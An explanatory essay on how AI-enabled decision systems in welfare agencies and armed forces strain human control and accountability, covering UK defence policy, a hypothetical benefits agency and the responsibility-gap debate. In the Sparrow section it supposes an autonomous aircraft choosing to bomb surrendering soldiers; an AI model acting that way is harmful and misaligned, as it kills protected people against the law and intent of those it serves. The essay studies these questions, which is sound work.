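# Human control and accountability when AI systems speed up, filter and automate decisions

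## What control and accountability require, and how AI disturbs them

Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make many decisions. Software scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending, recommends a treatment, labels a radar track as hostile, or stops a payment that looks like fraud. An AI-enabled decision system consists of the people, software and procedures that together produce such a decision, with AI doing at least one step. A person usually still signs off on the decision, and the law and the public tend to treat that person as the one who made it. Whether they are right to do so depends on what control and accountability require. Both ideas took shape when software played a much smaller part in officials' decisions.

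### The captain and the ship

In the traditional picture, one identifiable person has the authority to decide, the information to decide well, enough time to think and the power to change what happens, so it makes sense to ask that person afterwards why things went as they did. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* repeats a fitting example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a sea captain gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship with everyone aboard. The captain was responsible for his passengers because their safety was his job. He was responsible for the wreck because his drinking helped to cause it, although he always blamed the winter storms. The courts found him legally responsible, and Hart adds that he was also morally responsible for the deaths. Since the captain was responsible in all these senses, there was little need to distinguish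 them. When software and a few departments stand between the decision and the harm, different people start to be responsible in different senses.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on Hart's list. Causal responsibility, the least demanding sense, requires only being one cause among several, so it can apply to a storm as well as a person. Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a job. Legal responsibility is liability to punishment or to paying compensation, and its conditions vary with the area of law. A negligence claim, for instance, requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and a harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. Moral responsibility requires that the person was a cause, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Blame also requires that the person fell short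 of a duty or of the care that others may expect.

A person can cause a harm without deserving blame for it. In an example from Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a child runs into a visitor walking down a hall, causing him to break the owner's Ming vase. The visitor is among the causes of the breakage, but he had no control over it and is not to blame.

Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot have duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. This is the dominant view among philosophers, and no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so an inquiry into blame or liability has to look beyond the software. Porter and colleagues also hold that role responsibility requires a person to be able to do what the role demands. Their example is a driver whom a carmaker expects to take over instantly from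 an automated car. Similarly, if an employer writes an impossible duty into a job description, the employee holds the role but does not meet the conditions for blame.

### Answering to someone

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor, such as an official or agency, and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office, professional tribunal or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. Transparency also falls short of accountability, because an agency can publish everything about its software without any particular body having to examine it.

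Someone can also owe an explanation without being at fault. Duff imagines a driver who hits a parked car. The owner may demand an explanation straight away, and the driver owes one even if there was a good reason for the crash, such as a small boy running into the road. An agency can likewise owe an account of a harm for which nobody deserves blame, so accountability may survive where moral responsibility is hard to find.

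Accountability does need an actor, though, and in large organisations forums often struggle to identify one. Policies and decisions pass through many committees and desks, and people leave before their ideas turn out badly, so conduct becomes the product of what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Scholars call this the problem of many hands. Computing made it worse well before machine learning did. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up on accident reports, and investigators found it hard to blame any single person. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in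 a Computerized Society*, listed many hands as one barrier to accountability, alongside software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies owning software without being liable for it.

### Being able to change the outcome

Human control is a person's actual ability to understand, shape, change or stop what a system does in the time available. It overlaps with accountability but is not the same. Bovens points out that orders, budgets and laws all direct conduct without requiring anyone to explain themselves to a forum. Conversely, a minister may have to answer to parliament for software that the minister could not have stopped.

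The word "actual" matters in this definition. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person who oversees AI needs the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. They warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. They also argue that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. If that is right, an organisation that gives its reviewers too little time or information weakens both the safeguard and its case for blaming them.

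People who oversee machines seem to feel something similar. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more widely, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. Whoever is in control must be able to sense what is going on, decide and intervene, with enough capacity and reaction time to deal with whatever gets in the way. The paper adds that control is relative to a person or group and to a level. A department that meets its savings target every month can be in control at its own level while nobody inside it can explain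 or undo a particular decision soon enough to help the person it hurt. The narrower definition is more useful for working out who should answer to that person.

Meaningful human control is human control strong enough to affect outcomes and to make it fair to hold someone responsible for them. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the British organisation Article 36 popularised it from 2013 (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*). The worry was that someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer signals a target, without understanding why, controls very little. How to test whether human control is meaningful remains an open question.

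### Support, automation and the loop

A decision-support system ranks, summarises or recommends, and a person formally decides. In an automated decision, the software's output takes effect without a person deciding. European data-protection law refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which the consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains as decisions without meaningful human intervention. A decision can therefore count as automated even if a person is involved somewhere in the process. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary of work by the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists as a myth the belief that human supervision means a decision is not automated.

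Partly automated systems sometimes deserve more worry than fully automated ones. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, compare software that only calculates risk scores for criminal justice with software that translates company news for a financial paper without human help. The risk scores may well need closer attention because much more depends on them.

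A second set of terms describes the person's role. A person *in the loop* must approve each action, and a person *on the loop* can watch and interrupt. When people are *out of the loop*, the system runs without them once someone has started it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons this way, by whether they fire only on a human command, under an operator who can override them, or with no human input. Other labels can span more than one of these categories. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US military's directive on autonomous weapons used "autonomous weapon system" for some weapons under human supervision as well.

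These terms are hard to apply in a real office. A hypothetical benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Software flags 500 claims and pauses payment on each until one of five officers has reviewed it. Each officer has 100 claims to review, which leaves 4.8 minutes per claim in an eight-hour day without breaks. Because only 100 claims are fraudulent, at least 400 of the 500 paused payments belong to honest people, even if the software catches every fraudulent claim.

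The officers' role depends on the action. They are in the loop for the decision to release or refuse a flagged claim. For the pause, they are on the loop at best, because it takes effect without anyone's approval before an officer opens the file, and they can only lift it later. The other 9,500 claims go through without an officer looking at them, so the agency could accurately describe only 5 per cent of the claims as human-reviewed.

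### Three ways to lose hold of a decision

AI can weaken the officers' control by filtering what they see, taking over steps that people used to carry out, and changing after somebody has approved it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) names these three routes.

Filtering affects what the officer knows. If 20 fraudulent claims are among the 9,500 that the software let through, the officer will not find them by checking the other 500 more carefully. Those 500 arrive marked as suspicious, although at least four in five are honest, and the officer may see only the details that the software displays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparable case, in which American judges used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software produced them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. The volume of claims makes the filter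 hard to give up, because the agency would need 100 officers instead of five to read them all at the present pace. A score that combines a great many details is also hard to question, since it may offer no single reason for the officer to check.

When software takes over a process, people lose occasions to use their judgement. Suppose a caseworker who doubted a claim once had to write down a reason and persuade a supervisor before stopping the money. This was slow, and different caseworkers probably treated similar claims differently, but it produced a second opinion and a record that a forum would later ask to see. Now software can pause a payment without either. It can also pause 500 payments before the first caseworker logs in, a small example of the mismatch that Abbink and colleagues describe between the speed of AI systems and people's ability to step in responsibly. The complexity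 is partly organisational. A supplier built the model, a manager chose how many claims to flag, and another team runs the payments, so each can truthfully say that it did not cause the pause alone.

Post-deployment learning is change in a system's behaviour after release, through new data, retraining, updates or stored memory. It can make the original approval less reliable. Suppose the agency retrains the software every month on the officers' verdicts. If a hurried officer upholds a wrong pause, that verdict becomes a training example that makes similar mistakes more likely. By June, the system may be quite different from the one tested in January. Faster updates leave less time to test each version, and in a complex model even the developers may be unable to trace a wrong flag to the change that produced it.

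### One paused payment

An honest claimant's payment stops on Monday, and the rent is due on Wednesday. Control over that payment, unlike the sea captain's control over the ship, is divided among several offices. The officer can release the payment, but only once the file comes up, and has less than five minutes to look at it. The manager who settled on 500 flags and five officers has far more influence over how many such cases there are, but has never heard of this one. The developers know the model best but have no power over the payment.

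It is no easier to say who is accountable for it, because all of these people helped cause it. The officer is the obvious person to ask, since reviewing the claim was the officer's job, but the reply may be honest and still useless. Loi and Spielkamp describe a recruiter in a similar position, who is poorly trained, has little time, and works for managers who want her to use the software. She can sincerely explain that its ranking seemed the fairest guide she had. But she does not know that the tool is unsuitable for the post she is filling, so her reasons should not satisfy anyone, and blaming her would not restore accountability.

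A tribunal or parliamentary committee could try the strategies Bovens sets out for the problem of many hands. It could treat the agency as a single actor, which may get the claimant an explanation and some money without settling whether anybody did wrong. It could summon the head of the agency to answer for everyone below, at the risk of punishing one person for another's choice. It could blame every employee equally, which would be simple but plainly unjust. Or it could work out each individual's share of the responsibility, which Bovens thinks is morally the most adequate approach. That would be laborious, however, and might show that each person did something defensible.

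People disagree about what such an ending would mean. Some think an institution can always assign responsibility to somebody, since people chose to build, buy and use the software. Others think certain harms leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame. A more practical complaint is that human review is often a formality, so an officer's signature is poor evidence of who decided. Others care more about results, and would accept less human involvement if the software wronged fewer claimants than the caseworkers did. Some would stop looking for a single person in control and build control into the whole system, including design, purchasing, staffing, appeals and the power to switch the software off.

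## The view that people always remain responsible

An official asked about the claimant's unpaid rent could reply that somebody was responsible all along and that the agency's mistake was not deciding who. The UK Ministry of Defence takes this view in its 2022 policy. It accepts that AI may complicate older ideas of control, responsibility and accountability, but insists that people, as "unique moral agents", must always answer for whether the armed forces use AI ethically.

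The argument for this view is that software cannot hold duties or deserve blame, so responsibility for what it does must lie with the people who choose to build, buy, approve or activate it. The remaining question is which of these people are responsible, preferably settled before anything goes wrong.

The view that people always remain responsible is more convincing about duties than about blame. An institution can create a duty by assigning it, as a shipping company does when it gives a captain a ship. It cannot assign blame in advance, and some philosophers doubt that someone deserves blame for every harm, since showing that a machine is not to blame does not show that a person is. A defender of the view can concede this and still argue that assigning responsibility is useful. Officials who know beforehand that they will have to answer for a system have a reason to test it, question the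 supplier closely and sometimes reject it, and they can no longer use the computer as an excuse.

Armed forces were dividing up responsibility in this way long before AI. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes how this works in targeting, the process of choosing targets and matching weapons or other means to them. A British Targeting and Effects Directive sets out who or what may be a target and who may take which decisions. Rules of engagement define when forces may use their weapons. If a strike puts civilians at risk, staff must estimate and reduce the risk, and then someone with the authority to accept it must do so. Ministers and senior officials reserve decisions about the most sensitive targets for themselves. Nobody in this chain controls everything,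 but it is possible to say who was entitled to take any given decision. On the official view, AI adds to the work this system has to do but does not make it obsolete.

The comparison is weak in one respect. A general who delegates a decision to software instead of a captain removes from the chain a second person who could refuse an unlawful order and be questioned about it later.

### Responsibility as a condition of use

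The ministry's Responsibility principle begins with the three routes described earlier: filtering, automation and learning after deployment. The ministry writes that these developments "may complicate our understanding" of control. The requirements that follow are stricter than this mild wording, which could suggest that control itself remains intact and only needs a better description.

The ministry wants a clear and consistent account of how people exercise control, and of "the nature and limitations of that control". For the benefits agency, the means of control would include the officer's power to lift a pause and the manager's power to change the number of flags. By its nature, the officers' control over a pause comes only after the money has stopped. The limitations would include the 9,500 claims that no officer reads and the wait before a flagged file comes up. An agency might well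 prefer not to write these limitations down, because doing so records in advance what nobody there can control.

The ministry also wants a named owner for each element of a system and each risk, from development to decommissioning. This includes systems that combine AI with other components from several suppliers, and systems that move to a new setting. Some responsibility may lie outside the team that uses the system, with another part of the ministry or the companies that built the system. In effect, the ministry is trying to solve the problem of many hands in advance, by assigning responsibility while everyone is still in post.

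The most demanding rule concerns the duty holder, the person an organisation designates to manage activities that could endanger life. Nobody may deploy or use a system without clear lines of responsibility and accountability, and duty holders should not accept either unless they are satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks".

Combined with the duty-holder rule, the claim that people always remain responsible becomes a condition of use. If nobody has enough control over a system to accept responsibility for it, the system must not be used. The claim is doubtful as a description of the world, since it is easy to imagine a system that nobody adequately controls. But using such a system would breach the policy, not show that the policy is wrong.

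I think this is the best version of the official view, but it depends heavily on duty holders being willing to refuse.

The test is whether the duty holder is personally satisfied, and the policy has no scale for judging when control is commensurate. An officer who refuses also delays a programme that colleagues and suppliers want.

### Control without anyone watching

The ministry argues that people can exert "satisfactory and rigorous human control" over a system without supervising it while it runs, and that insisting on supervision may needlessly hamper performance. It gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the defences may need to detect a threat and open fire faster than a person could react.

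A sailor who had to confirm each shot at a hypersonic missile would mostly add delay. Hypersonic means at least five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 kilometres per second at sea level. If the ship's radar detects a missile travelling at that speed 25 kilometres away, the crew has about 15 seconds before it hits, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach it.

People then have to exercise control earlier, which the policy allows through "the setting of a system's operational parameters". A captain could decide whether to switch the defences on, which part of the sky they cover, how fast an object must be moving before they fire, and when to switch them off again. With older weapons too, a gunner cannot call back a shell but chooses when to fire it and where to aim, and few people would conclude that the gunner had no control over where it landed.

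The example suits the argument unusually well. Very little else over the sea moves like a hypersonic missile, so a few settings can separate the threat from nearly everything the ship must not hit, and hesitating may mean losing the ship. Neither is true of a system that searches a town for enemy fighters. The ministry's later guidance describes autonomous systems as ones whose overall activity may be predictable even though individual actions may not be. This unpredictability hardly matters if it only affects which of two missiles the ship shoots down first, but in the town it may mean that the system kills a civilian.

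The ministry does not claim that settings are enough everywhere. It wants the form of human control decided case by case, uses teams of people and machines as its default, and says that a more autonomous system is not necessarily more capable. It also opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". What that phrase requires in practice depends on who judges the context.

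The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, leaves a similar gap. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. It covers only weapons, whereas the British principles extend to back-office software, but it sets out a more definite procedure. Many autonomous weapons need approval from specified senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Certain defences of ships and bases against very fast or massed attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them. The British example of the hypersonic missile does not include that condition.

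### From principle to procedure

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually called JSP 936, was issued in November 2024 and gives instructions for putting the ministry's principles into practice. It applies to staff at every stage of a system's life, from researchers and buyers to users, and treats responsibility as distributed among them. Each context of use needs its own statement of who is responsible, and staff must re-examine it when the context changes. If the ministry buys a civilian robot, for instance, the team must identify how military conditions differ from those the robot was designed for and test how much its performance drops.

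Risk ratings determine the level at which a decision is made. When assessors rate the risk of an AI component as major or higher, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and obtain agreement at the appropriate level. Responsible AI Senior Officers do much of the work in the ministry's large organisations. The heads of those organisations may delegate authority to them, but must make sure the officers are competent and adequately resourced. An officer without staff or expertise could be unable to check anything.

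JSP 936 also covers filtering, and says that when AI gives an operator "advice", staff should identify other sources of information and where they come from, so that the organisation can tell how strongly the AI influences the decision. They should also work out what would happen if the AI's output were wrong. The ministry notes that errors in such systems can be subtle, since a language model may mislead someone with a plausible but false answer without visibly failing.

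JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended good practice. Staff must label a digital system as AI-based and disclose when they have used AI to produce a document. JSP 936 only recommends that staff find out how far the AI is steering the operator, although this step bears most directly on control.

The ministry's cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are still in development. The ministry says organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance. That is a sensible way to introduce a large set of rules, but it allows a hurried programme to carry on with a plan to comply instead of stopping. The ministry also expects that, whatever the underlying concept, a team could develop or modify a system until it achieves meaningful human control. It accepts that this may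 be impossible for some concepts, but thinks that much less likely. A duty holder who wants to refuse a system outright would therefore be going against the ministry's general expectation.

An organisation can assign responsibility for the use of everyday software with little effort. JSP 936 excludes common office tools when the material they produce carries little risk, and leaves users responsible for checking the output. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) uses a freedom of information request to show that the ministry relies on individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This may be adequate for a routine memo, but without a central record the ministry will struggle to notice if many careful people are missing the same kind of error.

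### Answering for what one cannot control

Naming a responsible person does not give that person more time, better information or a switch that works. Defenders of the official view can reply that the duty-holder rule requires people to refuse a role that lacks these things. Whether the rule works under pressure is partly an empirical question, and the ministry's plans for faster targeting are an obvious case to study.

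The ministry announced the Digital Targeting Web in May 2025. This set of connected systems will link "sensors", which detect possible targets, to "deciders" and then to "effectors", which act on the decision. According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, the government has committed to a first usable version in 2026 and to delivering the web in 2027. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, describes it as decision support for human operators.

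POST gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, drones approach a British base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot the drones down. The human decision is easy to identify. In the second, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. The example ends before anyone decides to fire. A commander would presumably make that decision, but by then the software has helped identify the target and choose the weapon.

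One of the programme's principles is hard to reconcile with the 2022 policy. The programme's core team wrote that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues, whom the UK Defence Journal quotes at length, object that safeguards inherently slow a process because they add steps to it. This is slightly overstated, because a list of protected sites that lawyers prepared in advance can save time when nobody has to argue again about whether a hospital is protected. But the duty-holder rule has to constrain tempo to have any effect. If a duty holder lacks adequate control, the system should not go ahead, and preparing in advance does not remove that delay.

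The RUSI researchers also expect the gap between control and accountability to grow. In counter-terrorism campaigns, ministers and senior officials took a close interest in individual operations planned over weeks. In a war with hundreds of strikes a day, mid-level and even junior commanders will have to authorise most of them, and some strikes will cause serious civilian harm. The researchers write that ministers "will bear the political consequences for actions outside their control".

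This is an ordinary form of accountability, since Parliament needs somebody to question and ministers have always answered for subordinates they never met. It is harder to defend given the ministry's own demand that control match the risk. The researchers suggest that ministers should become more comfortable with delegation, or at least set more precise parameters for targeting. The second suggestion supports the official view better, because a minister who decides how much risk to civilians a junior commander may accept has some real control and can fairly be asked to defend that limit. The commander can be asked about the strike, but neither can say much about why the software ranked one target above another, unless the division of responsibilities extends to the people who built and tested it.

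The American campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how little an inquiry can learn from the bare claim that humans are responsible. Palantir, whose Maven software helps the US military to manage targeting, has repeatedly said that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, an article by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, sets this claim beside a Bloomberg investigation of how they did so. Officials had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, and they finished in days work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Strikes on a school in Minab reportedly killed over 150 people, mainly children, and the RUSI researchers note that the strikes have been attributed to human error. Palantir's statement may be entirely accurate about who approved the targets, but it does not show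 that those people had a fair chance of catching a mistake.

British ministers are reconsidering how often a person must choose the target, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but also that forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". This may be a smaller change than it sounds, since the 2022 policy already allowed a ship's defences to fire without human approval. The size of the change will depend largely on whether the exceptions stay close to that case and on who decides when one applies.

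Outsiders have few ways of finding out. The ministry set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel to scrutinise its approach, but the panel could only advise, and the senior official responsible for the policy chaired it. By June 2022 the panel had met three times and had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety. It could not impose consequences on anybody, so it was not a forum in Bovens's sense.

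Computer Weekly reports that Drone Wars UK has called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That criticism is fair for the term "context-appropriate", but less fair for the duty-holder rule, which is specific enough to check. A parliamentary committee could ask how many duty holders have refused a system because they could not control it, and what happened to the system afterwards.

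## The view that some harms leave nobody fairly to blame

A duty holder could check everything the ministry's rule requires and accept the role in good faith, and the system could still cause a harm that nobody had foreseen. Some philosophers expect AI to make such cases common. They think blaming the duty holder would then be unjust, however clear the paperwork, because nobody had the kind of control that blame requires.

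### Machines that learn on the job

The best-known version of the argument, Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. If a candle burns down a house while working normally, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to do that. For complicated machines, the division depends on the operating manual, which tells operators what the machine will do and so gives them control over it and responsibility for the results.

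A machine that goes on learning in use upsets this arrangement, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience it gathered after leaving the factory. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if that person had enough control over its cause, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act otherwise.
2. A learning machine can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or prevent.
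3. When such behaviour causes harm, neither the maker nor the operator deserves blame for it.
4. The machine cannot deserve blame, and nobody else had more control over it than its maker and operator.
5. Some harms therefore leave nobody who deserves blame.

Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. In a second version, the vehicle films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the worst of it, but it still falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and worked as intended, and that the vehicle was acting on what it had learned on Mars.

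Matthias accepts that blameless losses already happen, as the sandstorm example shows, but he thinks learning machines will make them much more frequent. He also thinks people will keep using these machines because simpler programs cannot do the same jobs. Some of the machines' mistakes are unavoidable. For example, a lift system has to try things out to learn the traffic in a 90-floor tower, and one day it may strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense.

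The lift's maker could not have predicted that particular wait, but knew that some bad waits would happen. Matthias considers this point but dismisses it, because a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not rule out an error. He concedes in a footnote, though, that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This concession is important because people often know that a kind of accident will happen without knowing when or to whom, and much of the later debate is about whether that knowledge is enough to blame them.

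### A war crime without a criminal

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when an autonomous aircraft does it.

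The programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever sends it into battle accepts the risk. Sparrow also argues that a machine with real autonomy will make choices its programmers could not predict or control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

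Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But autonomous weapons are supposed to be attractive because they choose targets well, and the more a machine really chooses, the less the officer's orders determine what it does. Eventually the officer would be blamed for a decision he or she did not make.

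The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. An army could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy, and to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* questions whether machines are beyond punishment, but even if a machine could be punished, that would not show that the officer was to blame.

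Sparrow's conclusion that using such weapons is wrong also depends on the premise that a just war requires somebody who can answer for the deaths in it, partly because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that individual accidents may leave nobody to blame, but argues that an army should not use a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame for the deaths it causes. He compares the weapons with child soldiers, who make their own decisions without being fully responsible for them.

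The artillery comparison also limits Sparrow's argument. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument applies fully only to machines between tools and persons, which act for their own reasons but cannot be held responsible for their actions. A missile that mistakes a bus for a tank is unreliable, but it is still comparable to artillery. AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, are harder to classify. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for them may become too diffuse to have any effect, and that this matters most when an agent has become important to a fragile network.

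### Many hands without any learning

A harm can also leave nobody fairly to blame when no machine learning is involved. Suppose the benefits agency combines a data broker's records, a software company's scoring model, a contractor's code for joining the two and its own payment system. Each part handles 99 per cent of claims correctly, as its specification requires, and an error in any part makes the decision wrong. If the errors are independent, about 3.9 per cent of decisions will be wrong, or 394 out of 10,000 a day. Everyone involved can show that their own part met its specification, and no part accounts for much more than a quarter of the errors.

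Nissenbaum's 1996 paper on accountability described four levels at which many hands contribute to a computer system. A software company may have no single person who makes all the development decisions. Separate teams write separate modules, programs rely on other programs, and a fault in the hardware can be hard to tell from a fault in the code. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, adds the general-purpose models that one company trains and another adapts to a narrow task. Many people have already worked on such a model before the second company adapts it.

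Nissenbaum held that people are to blame for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault. When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused the harm. Calling errors "bugs" obscures fault by making them sound like a natural hazard of software. Blaming the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting, draws attention away from the people who could be at fault.

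Machine learning has made blaming bugs a more plausible excuse. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, developers expect a skin-cancer detector to be right 94 per cent of the time, so they can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected errors. If accuracy later drops, they may call that a bug too, although the cause may be negligence.

Someone may still be to blame even when these barriers make that person hard to find. Cooper and colleagues themselves think people can overcome the technical challenge of tracing a harm back through a pre-trained model. Playing only a small part in a harm also does not always excuse someone. In a case from *Being implicated*, three passers-by separately ignore the cries of a man pinned under a beam. Two people could have saved him but one could not, so no single person's neglect explains his death. Indignation at all three still seems fitting,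 since each had good reason to stop.

The benefits agency's suppliers have a better defence than the passers-by, because each of them did something reasonable. The agency lacks that defence, because it could have multiplied four numbers before combining the parts. In *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) suggest how such a calculation might be missed. Analysts understand the method and decision makers know the awkward cases, and each side can assume that a problem is the other's responsibility. In their example, an algorithm shortens delivery routes so efficiently that it removes the slack drivers relied on. The client may have demanded this, or the analyst may have caused it unknowingly by choosing a standard measure of a good route.

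Groups that decide together may have to accept some loss of responsibility. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), a formal study of group decisions, cites a theorem by Braham and van Hees about groups that judge options against several criteria. For example, three officials might vote on whether a system is accurate and whether it is lawful, and the agency buys it if both votes pass. One official votes yes twice, another thinks the system is accurate but unlawful, and the third thinks it is lawful but inaccurate. Both votes pass by two to one, so the agency buys a system that two of the three officials would have rejected. According to the theorem, a procedure of this general kind can avoid both responsibility gaps and "fragmentation", roughly the splitting of responsibility for one outcome among several people, only if a single person dictates the result. Few agencies would want to give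 up second opinions to avoid these problems.

### Four different gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) use the term *culpability gap* for a shortage of people to blame, and argue that people often confuse it with three other problems. One of these is the *moral accountability gap*, which opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the software's diagnosis is right.

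A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. When an agency automates decisions, discretion moves from the caseworkers who meet claimants to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies that parliament does not oversee. Loi and Spielkamp add that an employee denied a promotion by software may be entitled to an explanation from the personnel department, but not from the manager who pressed the department to use the software.

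The *active responsibility gap* concerns duties that people have before anything goes wrong. Someone who designs or uses a system may not know that preventing harm is part of the job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products make life more comfortable and that their effect on privacy is not her concern. They also imagine soldiers who know the law but use a new weapon illegally because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

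The three routes by which AI weakens control tend to open different gaps in responsibility. Filtering mainly damages moral accountability, since the benefits officer cannot explain why one claim came up for review and another did not. Sparrow noticed the same difficulty with cockpit displays on which AI marks aircraft as friend or foe, because the pilot decides to fire largely on the basis of the label. Automation mainly opens the public accountability gap, by moving choices into code and contracts, but it can also open the active responsibility gap if staff stop thinking of the results as theirs to prevent. Learning after deployment most directly affects culpability, because people can no longer foresee what the system will do. These effects overlap, however. A process that runs too fast for anyone to stop can also excuse everyone involved, and a secret filter can leave a parliamentary committee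 as unable as an officer to find out why a case was selected.

Closing one gap may leave another open. If a supplier fully explains its model a month after the harm, the agency can give the claimant a proper answer, but the explanation comes too late to give anyone the foresight that blame would require.

### Whether the gap is real

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies into those that doubt such gaps exist, those that accept them without much concern, and those that treat them as a serious problem. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, doubts they exist, arguing that responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, describes his approach as corrective and forward-looking. The approach works well for active responsibility, since an agency can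 require its staff to repair a system and help the people it hurt, whoever was at fault. But it does not undermine the first premise, because a flexible process still doesn't make it fair to blame someone who could not have known.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny the gap for a different reason. They argue that either nobody is to blame for a harm, so no culprit is missing, or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators and others. On this view, if the machine is not a moral agent, the bombing Sparrow describes was a terrible accident rather than a crime, and the proper question is whether the people behind the weapon had kept its risks to an acceptable level.

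This is a good answer to the puzzle, but it leaves most of Matthias's position intact. Some harms still leave nobody to blame, and the only dispute is whether to call that a gap. Perhaps the word covers more than one problem. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and proposes two replacements, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The benefits agency could have one problem without the other, since it might know exactly who is responsible for a payment and still have given control over it to someone else.

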